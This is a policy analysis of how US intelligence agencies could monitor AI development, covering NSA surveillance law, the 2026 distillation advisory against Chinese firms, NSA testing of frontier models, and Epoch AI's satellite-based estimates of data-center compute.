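At close range, traffic patterns can reveal a lot even when the traffic is encrypted. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed that the sizes of encrypted packets from AI chatbots revealed the lengths of the words in the answers. They reconstructed 29 percent of the answers and identified the topic of 55 percent. Several providers have since added padding to hide the sizes. The experiment covered a finished model's answers to users, and nobody has published a comparable result for training.

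### The operation against Huawei

The best-documented NSA operation against a Chinese technology company, code-named Shotgiant, targeted the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported it in March 2014, based on the Snowden documents.

The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military. It also wanted to learn how Huawei's equipment worked, because many of the agency's targets in other countries communicated through Huawei products. With that knowledge, the agency could enter those countries' networks to spy or, if the president ordered it, to attack.

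NSA operators got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. According to *Der Spiegel*, they copied a list of more than 1,400 customers, training documents for engineers and the source code of some products. Huawei routed its employees' email through Shenzhen, and from January 2009 the NSA could read a large part of it, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang. According to one document, the agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

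The Huawei case makes it plausible that the NSA could get into a large Chinese AI company. An equally successful operation against an AI developer would answer most of the questions that satellites can't. Email would show who was training what, and when. Training code and test results would be on the same kind of internal server as Huawei's source code, and a model file is small enough to copy over a few nights if nobody notices the traffic.

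The Huawei operation is weaker evidence that the NSA has done so, or could do it as easily now. It is more than 15 years old, and Chinese companies have known about it since 2014. The operation also became public through a boastful internal presentation, which would be much less likely to mention Chinese companies the agency tried and failed to enter. Although the NSA had good access, the published documents do not show whether Huawei had military ties, which the operation was partly meant to find out.

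Chinese authorities have accused the NSA of many other intrusions. In 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 said that the NSA had stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA employees and accused them of attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time. The NSA has not confirmed these accusations, outsiders have not been able to check most of the evidence, and the Chinese government has an interest in making them. None of the three cases concerns a company's AI training.

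Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’* (2026) reports the closest thing to a recent American statement, a speech by Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director. He said signals intelligence resources are assigned to follow Chinese activities such as support for Iran and Russia, and he called AI development directly relevant to the Chinese threat. He did not name any AI developer as a target. The NSA probably follows at least some AI developers, but no public document shows which ones it follows or how well.

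### The limits on watching American developers

The law treats American developers differently from foreign ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence uses a standard definition of "United States person" in a section of its 2027 bill on the Department of Homeland Security. The definition covers citizens, permanent residents, groups made up largely of them, and corporations chartered in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Executive Order 12333 has nearly the same definition.

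Where a company is chartered therefore matters more than who owns it. Google is a U.S. person, but under the Defense Department rules that bind the NSA, its AI subsidiary's British company is not. An American subsidiary of a private Chinese AI company counts as a U.S. person unless the Chinese government directs and controls it.

Section 702 also bars the government from using it to target anyone inside the United States, even a Chinese citizen working at a laboratory in San Francisco. It prohibits reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner abroad in order to read the messages of a particular person in the United States.

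The government generally needs an individual order from the surveillance court to intercept the communications of an American company or its staff inside the country, and it must show that the target is tied to a foreign power. An engineer who secretly sends model files to Chinese intelligence might well meet that test, but a company that trains a very powerful model for its own purposes does not, no matter how dangerous officials think the model is.

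Protections for Americans abroad have become less clear since the June lapse, which removed the whole part of FISA that contained Section 702. That part also included Section 704, which had required a court order to target an American outside the country. Until Congress restores it, protection in new cases seems to depend on the executive order, which requires the attorney general's approval but not a judge's.

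The NSA still collects some messages from American developers incidentally. If a researcher at a Chinese company is a target and writes to a former classmate at Anthropic, the agency gets both sides of the exchange. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* presents this as the only way the program captures information about Americans, and says strict rules govern how that information is used. Reports normally leave out the American's name. An official who needs it must ask for it, and Section 602 of the Senate bill would require a written request that explains why.

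This collection gives the NSA an accidental and patchy view of American AI work. The agency might learn that a foreign spy claims to have stolen a model, but it could not track a company's training runs from such fragments. It can learn much more from developers who choose to talk to it, as some do for security advice and model testing.

### The dispute over searching Americans' messages

Critics and defenders of Section 702 mostly agree that the government should be able to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They disagree about how FBI, CIA or NSA staff should be allowed to search the collected messages for a particular American. No judge has to approve such a search. A warrant rule would normally require an official to get a court's approval before searching the database for an American AI researcher. The rule would not protect a researcher at a foreign company.

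The case for a warrant rests largely on the FBI's record. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a 2022 court opinion documenting more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but a secret March 2026 ruling makes the recent figures harder to trust. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the three agencies had used filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as searches. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government missed a September deadline to publish the ruling or a summary. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many searches the official count leaves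 out.

Defenders reply that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares a search to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that a search needs no separate warrant. But a federal appeals court held in 2019 that a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and a trial judge later found that the FBI had violated one resident's rights. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that requiring a second approval would be a mistake in cases of terrorism or espionage. His argument has some force for AI, because an investigator who suspects that a spy has approached an American engineer may want to search for the engineer's name before having enough evidence for a warrant.

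### The 2027 authorization bills

In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that it had approved its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3. Section 501 would let the NSA's director evaluate "intelligence related to national security" and pass it to officials. This wording is not limited to signals intelligence, so an NSA analyst might be able to combine an intercepted chip order with NGA's pictures of the building the chips went to, and issue the result as the NSA's own assessment. Section 507 would write into law the director's role in coordinating signals intelligence across the agencies.

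Other provisions could create more demand for intelligence on foreign AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that Section 709 would require an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the government licensed an export of AI technology. Analysts would have to find out who the foreign buyer was and what the buyer planned to do, and intercepted messages are one of the few sources for that. Section 710 would have the NSA's director review how well the government finds and weighs security flaws in AI systems. Under the existing process, officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret, perhaps for use in an intrusion.

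The bill's main provision for American developers, Section 701, would start a three-year trial in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares intelligence with developers that work for the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The center could warn them, for example, that a foreign group was systematically querying their models to copy the models' abilities. Section 704 would have the center offer researchers a place to test companies' unreleased models, with the companies' consent. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill, which would also write the center into law and expand its role.

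The Senate bill states that nothing in Section 701 authorizes collection on U.S. persons that another law does not already allow. Developers could report what they saw on their own systems, and the bill would exempt those reports from public disclosure. The reports would give the NSA more information about American AI companies than it has now, but mainly information the companies chose to share.

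## What is publicly known of the agencies' work on AI

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI an intelligence priority. The agencies carry out such orders in secret, but American officials made two detailed sets of accusations against Chinese developers in 2026, which give some idea of what the government knows. To learn about American developers, the NSA depends mostly on companies that agree to let it test their models.

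### The orders on foreign AI

The first presidential order on the subject, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), was mainly about protecting American AI. It gave National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, so that the agencies would get better at identifying foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and related industries such as chipmaking. An analyst following this instruction would look for foreign spying on American companies rather than estimate how many chips China has. A classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI and may have gone further.

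The 90 days ended on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office. The priorities are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the review changed them.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the intelligence agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also recommended that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip export controls, and watch for countries through which smugglers might divert chips. These recommendations don't bind an agency the way a presidential order does.

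The binding order followed on June 5, 2026, when the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum and is now in force. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the AI technology stack, which it defines to include chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services, networking, training data and the models themselves. The order therefore covers a Chinese data center and any model its owner trains there.

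Several details limit what outsiders can conclude from the memorandum's order on foreign AI. The order has no deadline, though most of the memorandum's other tasks are due in 90 or 120 days. Trump gave the NSA's director five tasks by name, all concerning computing facilities, security, testing or the sharing of models inside the government. The memorandum does not mention the NRO, but the order on foreign AI reaches both agencies through the Director of National Intelligence. The White House also promised a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, which is more likely to contain any specific targets.

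Before June 2026, the main reason to think the agencies were watching foreign AI sites was their obvious motive. The memorandum is much better evidence because it is a written instruction. That instruction still has to be carried out through NGA's and the NSA's secret requirements, where data centers compete with missiles and ships for priority.

The NRO's disclosures about its own AI work concern its use of AI, not its monitoring of other developers' AI. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* describes a cluster of AI chips called the Ultra Dense Environment. The NRO uses it to check models that help task satellites, test satellites after launch and combine satellite data.

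### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The agencies objected to companies distilling other companies' models on a large scale, using false accounts and violating the terms of use.

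According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the companies reached the American models largely through "transfer stations", resellers that charge a fraction of the official price and hide where requests come from. They sent thousands to millions of questions on a single topic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. The agencies dated the earliest campaigns to late 2024 and the most recent to mid-2026.

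The table combines these two accounts with CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | American models it allegedly queried | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and automated tasks in Qwen |
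| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and automated tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but most of the American models that SecureWorld lists came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The original V3 can't have been trained on answers from GPT-5, for example. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names.

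None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that upcoming talks between the two governments explained the timing.

### Company logs or interception

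Much of the advisory could have come from the American companies' own records. A provider such as Anthropic can see which of its models an account uses, how often, what prompts it sends and who pays for it. The provider can also see that hundreds of accounts have similar registration details, or that a new account reaches its maximum usage immediately.

Two details in the September advisory point strongly to this source. Both had appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 description of campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and that DeepSeek had sent prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba, according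 to The Next Web, so four of the six names were already public. StepFun and Z.AI were less familiar, but both had allegedly queried Claude and GPT models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have found them in the same way.

Logs are less useful for learning what a Chinese company did with the answers. They can show that accounts linked to Moonshot AI asked Claude Fable 5 millions of questions, but not that Moonshot's engineers used the answers to train Kimi K3. An American company could infer this from the timing and type of the questions, or by testing whether Kimi K3 reproduces Claude's habits. Intercepted messages between Moonshot's engineers would show it directly.

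The agencies also described the companies' internal systems. According to SecureWorld, these included central software that directs requests to different providers, chooses routes partly by price and automatically removes identifying data. StepFun allegedly let its employees share pools of accounts, with the work spread evenly among them. A single American provider sees only the requests that reach it, so it would have trouble reconstructing a system that spans several competitors. The NSA could have learned how such software works by breaking into a company's network, as it once did at Huawei. But analysts could also have worked it out from several providers' logs, or a reseller could have described it to them. This part of the advisory suggests secret collection more strongly than any other, but it is far from proof.

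The claim that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" is harder to trace. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the three agencies may not have followed that standard in a cybersecurity notice. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. They may have intercepted a message in which a Chinese official discussed distillation, or they may equally have reasoned that Beijing watches its leading AI companies too closely to have missed the campaigns.

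The agencies needed neither logs nor interception to call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading. They said it left out the cost of data that the company had obtained by distillation. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report excludes earlier research and experiments from the total.

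The government had made a similar but vaguer accusation in April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". He also wrote, in a passage that PC Gamer reproduced from the Financial Times, that the government "has information" about the campaigns, but didn't say where it came from. The embassy called the claim "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such accusations earlier in the year, so Kratsios didn't need secret intelligence to write the memo.

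The advisory, even if every claim in it is right, covers only a small part of what goes into a training run. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens, and ten billion would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Developers mostly use distilled answers late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use software. The logs can therefore show which skills a company is trying to add to its next model, but they don't show where its chips are or when the main run began.

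The agencies' recommendations could change how much the government sees. The agencies asked American providers, cloud companies and resellers to share information about suspicious accounts, which would make it easier to follow one campaign across several services. They also suggested quietly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers too. If providers blocked the Chinese companies altogether, the government could no longer learn about them from their accounts.

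### The claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest, still unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the story in Arab News. The official's statement is the nearest public case of the US government claiming to know about a particular training run. Blackwell was Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time, and American export controls barred its sale to China. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

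The official also said that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The Standard's follow-up story, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, reported that, according to the official, DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips instead.

The official declined to tell Reuters how the government had obtained this information. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. In the statement Reuters printed, the Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and to politicizing trade and technology, but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

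The official's claims cover some of the questions that an agency would ask about a training run and leave out others.

| Question | What the official claimed |
|---|---|
| Where is the data center? | Probably Inner Mongolia |
| How large is it? | Nothing |
| Is it training a model? | Yes, DeepSeek's latest model |
| Who uses it? | DeepSeek |
| How capable is the model? | Nothing |

The official gave neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. DeepSeek had itself published far more about V3. Its technical report gives 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At 40 percent of the rated speed, the chip-hours in the report give:

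2.788 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = about 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone could do this calculation in December 2024 without a satellite or an intercept, but the official's statement isn't enough to do even a rough version for the 2026 model.

The central claim can't have come from satellite pictures alone, because they would show neither the type of chip nor the model. The claim about what DeepSeek planned to tell the public could have come from an intercepted message or from someone inside the company. It could also have been the official's guess, since a company that had trained on banned chips would have an obvious reason to hide it.

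The Decoder had already covered a press report that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips and that it needed Blackwells for its next model. An official who had read that report could have repeated much of it without access to any intelligence. The official added only the chips' location, qualified with "likely", and DeepSeek's plans to conceal the chips.

The official may also have had a political reason to speak. Trump had agreed in December to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, and the government was still arguing about the conditions. Opponents of the sale could use the official's claim. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that DeepSeek's dependence on smuggled Blackwells showed how short China was of its own chips, and why H200s would be a "lifeline". Supporters of sales, such as Nvidia's chief executive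 Jensen Huang, thought the sales would discourage Chinese companies like Huawei from catching up. The claim may still be true, but the Reuters report establishes only that an official made it, and the official's possible interest in the debate is a reason to want a second source.

### Testing American models

The NSA set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023. Much of the center's public work is advice. In May 2025, for example, it and partner agencies released guidance on protecting AI training data, which is listed on the NSA's *News & Highlights* page. In his memorandum, Biden also gave the NSA 120 days to develop, through the center, a way to run rapid classified tests of whether AI models could help hackers attack computer networks. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute remained the developers' main contact and ran the unclassified tests.

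Trump gave the NSA a larger part in an executive order of June 2, 2026, three days before his memorandum on national security. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order directs the NSA's director, the Treasury secretary and CISA's director to maintain a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the category that calls for more scrutiny.

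A developer can't stop the NSA from assessing its model and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026), though it can choose whether to give the government access to the model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The NSA can probably test any model sold to the public without asking the developer, because it can open an account like any other customer. It needs the developer's consent to examine a model before release. Early access is the most valuable kind for a government that wants to fix its own software before hackers get the same tool.

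In August the White House told developers that the voluntary program would leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI. The NSA can test an open-weight model once its developer has published it, but by then foreign hackers can download it too.

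The same openness helps the NSA study Chinese developers' models. The agency can download a published DeepSeek model and run the classified tests on it without the company's consent. The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and published the results. Budd wrote his letter because of reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. The government may learn more about foreign models, but if the reports are right, outsiders will learn less about how it rates them.

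Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants much wider access to AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported his remarks in late August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary program. According to ExecutiveGov, he also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. ExecutiveGov wrote that the NSA might use a model on the company's own computers, run it on a government system, or use it to test the security of classified networks.

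These arrangements give the agency different amounts of information. When the model stays on the company's computers, NSA staff can query it, but the company may be able to see what they ask. When it runs on a government system, they can test it with secret material, such as a copy of a real foreign network. They might also be able to examine the model file, if the contract allows.

The NSA can directly measure how capable a model is, which is what satellites are worst at showing. A tester can give the model a realistic network to attack and record whether it finds a way in.

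Access to a finished model reveals much less about how the developer made it. The file doesn't record which building the chips were in or how long they ran, and the tests usually come after most of the training is over. To follow a run in progress, the NSA would need the developer to report on it. Trump's June memorandum might give the agency some of this information, because it directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include help with vetting staff and protecting data centers. If a company invited an NSA team to advise on securing a site, the team would presumably learn where the site was and roughly what was inside.

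### Access to Anthropic's models, and the cost

The NSA's dealings with Anthropic show that this kind of access can be unstable, even for an agency that badly wants it. In April 2026 the NSA was one of the few agencies with access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not have access.

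By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted "any lawful use" of the company's models. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article from May carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model anyway. The NSA and Anthropic were finishing a classified contract that would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data.

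The next month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency did not lose all access to the company's models. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the NSA had been testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament".

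These tests of an American model could also help the NSA collect intelligence abroad. If Mythos can get into well-protected foreign networks, the agency could use it to get into a Chinese AI developer's network. Nobody has reported that it has done so.

The agencies also need a lot of computing power to run the newest models on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet. The May article, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other programs to buy some capacity sooner. A shortage of computing power had kept the NSA and the CIA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on those networks. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, refused to discuss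 the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

The $9 billion covers more than testing, because the agencies would use the same chips for everyday work such as finding overlooked intercepts. According to the August report, the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI, but that total included weapons and the defense of military networks. There is no reliable public figure for what the NSA spends on testing companies' models.

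Building and equipping one gigawatt of AI data centers costs roughly $40 billion, so $9 billion would pay for about 225 MW, around a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI uses at Abilene. That is ample for running and testing finished models, but a developer with several sites that size could train models that the agencies would struggle to reproduce.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. It first met in Washington that month. Asianet Newsable reported that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology would study the risks of AI on the force's behalf, with help from Nobel laureates. The force also set up committees on reporting and response, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability.

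None of the work Clayton described after the meeting was a collection task for the NSA or the NRO. The committee on reporting could matter to the NSA if it leads developers to tell the government about dangerous behavior by their models or thefts of them, much as companies told it about distillation.

Clayton spent part of his interview on spying against American developers. Earlier that month the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors said executives used the room to discuss confidential research and product plans. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people would go to overtake the United States, but he did not say a foreign government was behind it.

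The force may not need its own authority to watch foreign developers. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton is already responsible for carrying out the June order to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. He could make a Chinese data center or company a higher priority without announcing anything through the force.

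## What satellite studies of known data centers found

Official documents do not make clear how much the agencies' pictures reveal about a data center. Epoch AI and a few other groups outside government have measured data centers from commercial satellite images. Unlike the agencies, they publish their methods and some of their mistakes. Almost all the sites they have studied belong to owners who did not try to hide them.

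### From a news story to a count of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute's analysts usually gather company announcements, news stories, social media posts and entries from other databases before they look for a data center in overhead images. When the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they knew only that some were in Madison County. They searched the county on Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Because the buildings were already up, Epoch AI had missed the start of construction.

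Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers, and China is about 5,000 times as large. Searching China the same way would be much harder without a news story to narrow the area.

Once the analysts have a candidate site, they look for three kinds of equipment that warehouses and factories rarely have together. Cooling units appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. Chinese companies often put the substation inside a building, so an analyst may see only the cables coming out.

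The cooling equipment then provides an estimate of power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The analysts count the units and calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead

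The overhead allows for power supplies and lighting, which also give off heat. To get the facility's total power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other owners, unless they have better information.

The last step, from power to chips, does not use the picture at all:

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

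For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI sets this overhead at a factor of 1.74. A building with 79 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1 kW each would therefore hold about 45,000 chips. The analysts seldom know which chips a building contains, so they usually infer the type from separate estimates of which chips each company owned at the time. They assume that chips go into use about three months after sale.

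### How large the errors are

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The errors Epoch AI has found are smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had only another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

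These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Epoch AI's analysis more cautiously estimates that 80 percent of the model's IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 200 MW, that means roughly 143 to 280 MW.

Analysts can make larger mistakes when they misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar error that only doubled the estimate might have gone unnoticed.

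Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans on the outside, yet a single hall can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. For now, these halls are an exception to the rule that AI data centers have conspicuous cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space.

Other evidence can narrow an estimate considerably. At Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for each building's total power, including direct reports of capacity and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

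### Coverage, and the need for documents

Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Together they had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the computing capacity that AI chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten also give 15 percent, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

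Coverage roughly tripled in 13 months, even as the world's stock of chips grew. So the low figure in 2025 mostly reflected how many sites a small team had managed to study, and it is weak evidence of how many are visible from orbit. The team also deliberately prioritizes large data centers and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute's warning that sites under 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute."

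Much of this progress depended on public documents. An American company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and the power of each generator. Local governments often post these files online, and they are among Epoch AI's best sources for what a company will build next. Even in the United States, some local governments publish much less than others.

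A closed country could withhold all of it. Analysts could still count cooling units at a site they had already found, but they would have more trouble finding the site, checking the count or learning what the owner planned to add. They also couldn't fly a drone over the site. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify cooling equipment and to tell when a data center has started operating.

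The chip estimate would probably lose the most accuracy, because it requires a good idea of what the owner has bought. If DeepSeek does have smuggled Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, as the American official claimed in February, an analyst using ordinary sales figures would expect weaker chips there.

### Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, last updated in September 2026, shows how the steps work together. It lists three operating buildings with 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects two more buildings because Google has cleared enough land for them. The table's last column gives each building's power divided by its capacity.

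| Building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 1.98 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 1.65 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 | 0.20 |

All five buildings have the same power, but Epoch AI expects the last to have ten times the computing capacity of the first because it assumes later buildings will get better chips. It thinks Google already uses four versions of its TPU chip at the site. If Google had filled Building 3 with the same chips as Building 1, the site would look the same from above but have about 128,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000.

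One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This is close to the figure of about 212 MW derived from a site permit, which gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling overhead for a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2, so this capacity would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power in that one building, but Epoch AI lists 79 MW.

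An analyst with only the picture and the formula would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's final figure. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or the towers may serve more than one building. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for its timeline, and these may have supported the lower figure.

The dates are also inferences, based on construction progress rather than on detecting running computers. Epoch AI counted Building 1 as operational because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. It chose June 30, 2026 for Building 3 because little construction work remained in mid-May.

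These figures are enough for a rough upper limit on a training run. Suppose Google used all 199,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, at 10^15 FLOP per second each and 35 percent of the rated speed:

199,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds = about 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is near the largest published estimates of the compute used to train any model. The 35 percent is an assumption that can't be checked from images. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model. Values between 25 and 45 percent would give about 4 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

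The number format matters even more. Epoch AI rates the H100 at almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second because it counts 8-bit operations, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. With the same 35 percent, that rating would double the result to about 10^27 FLOP.

Google would also have to use the whole site, with its several types of chip, for one training run. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. It names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as Omaha's user but marks this as speculative. Google also needs chips for search, its chatbot and its cloud customers. The calculation therefore shows what Google could have trained at Omaha in 90 days, but it is not evidence that Google did so.

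### Comparing companies' announcements with images

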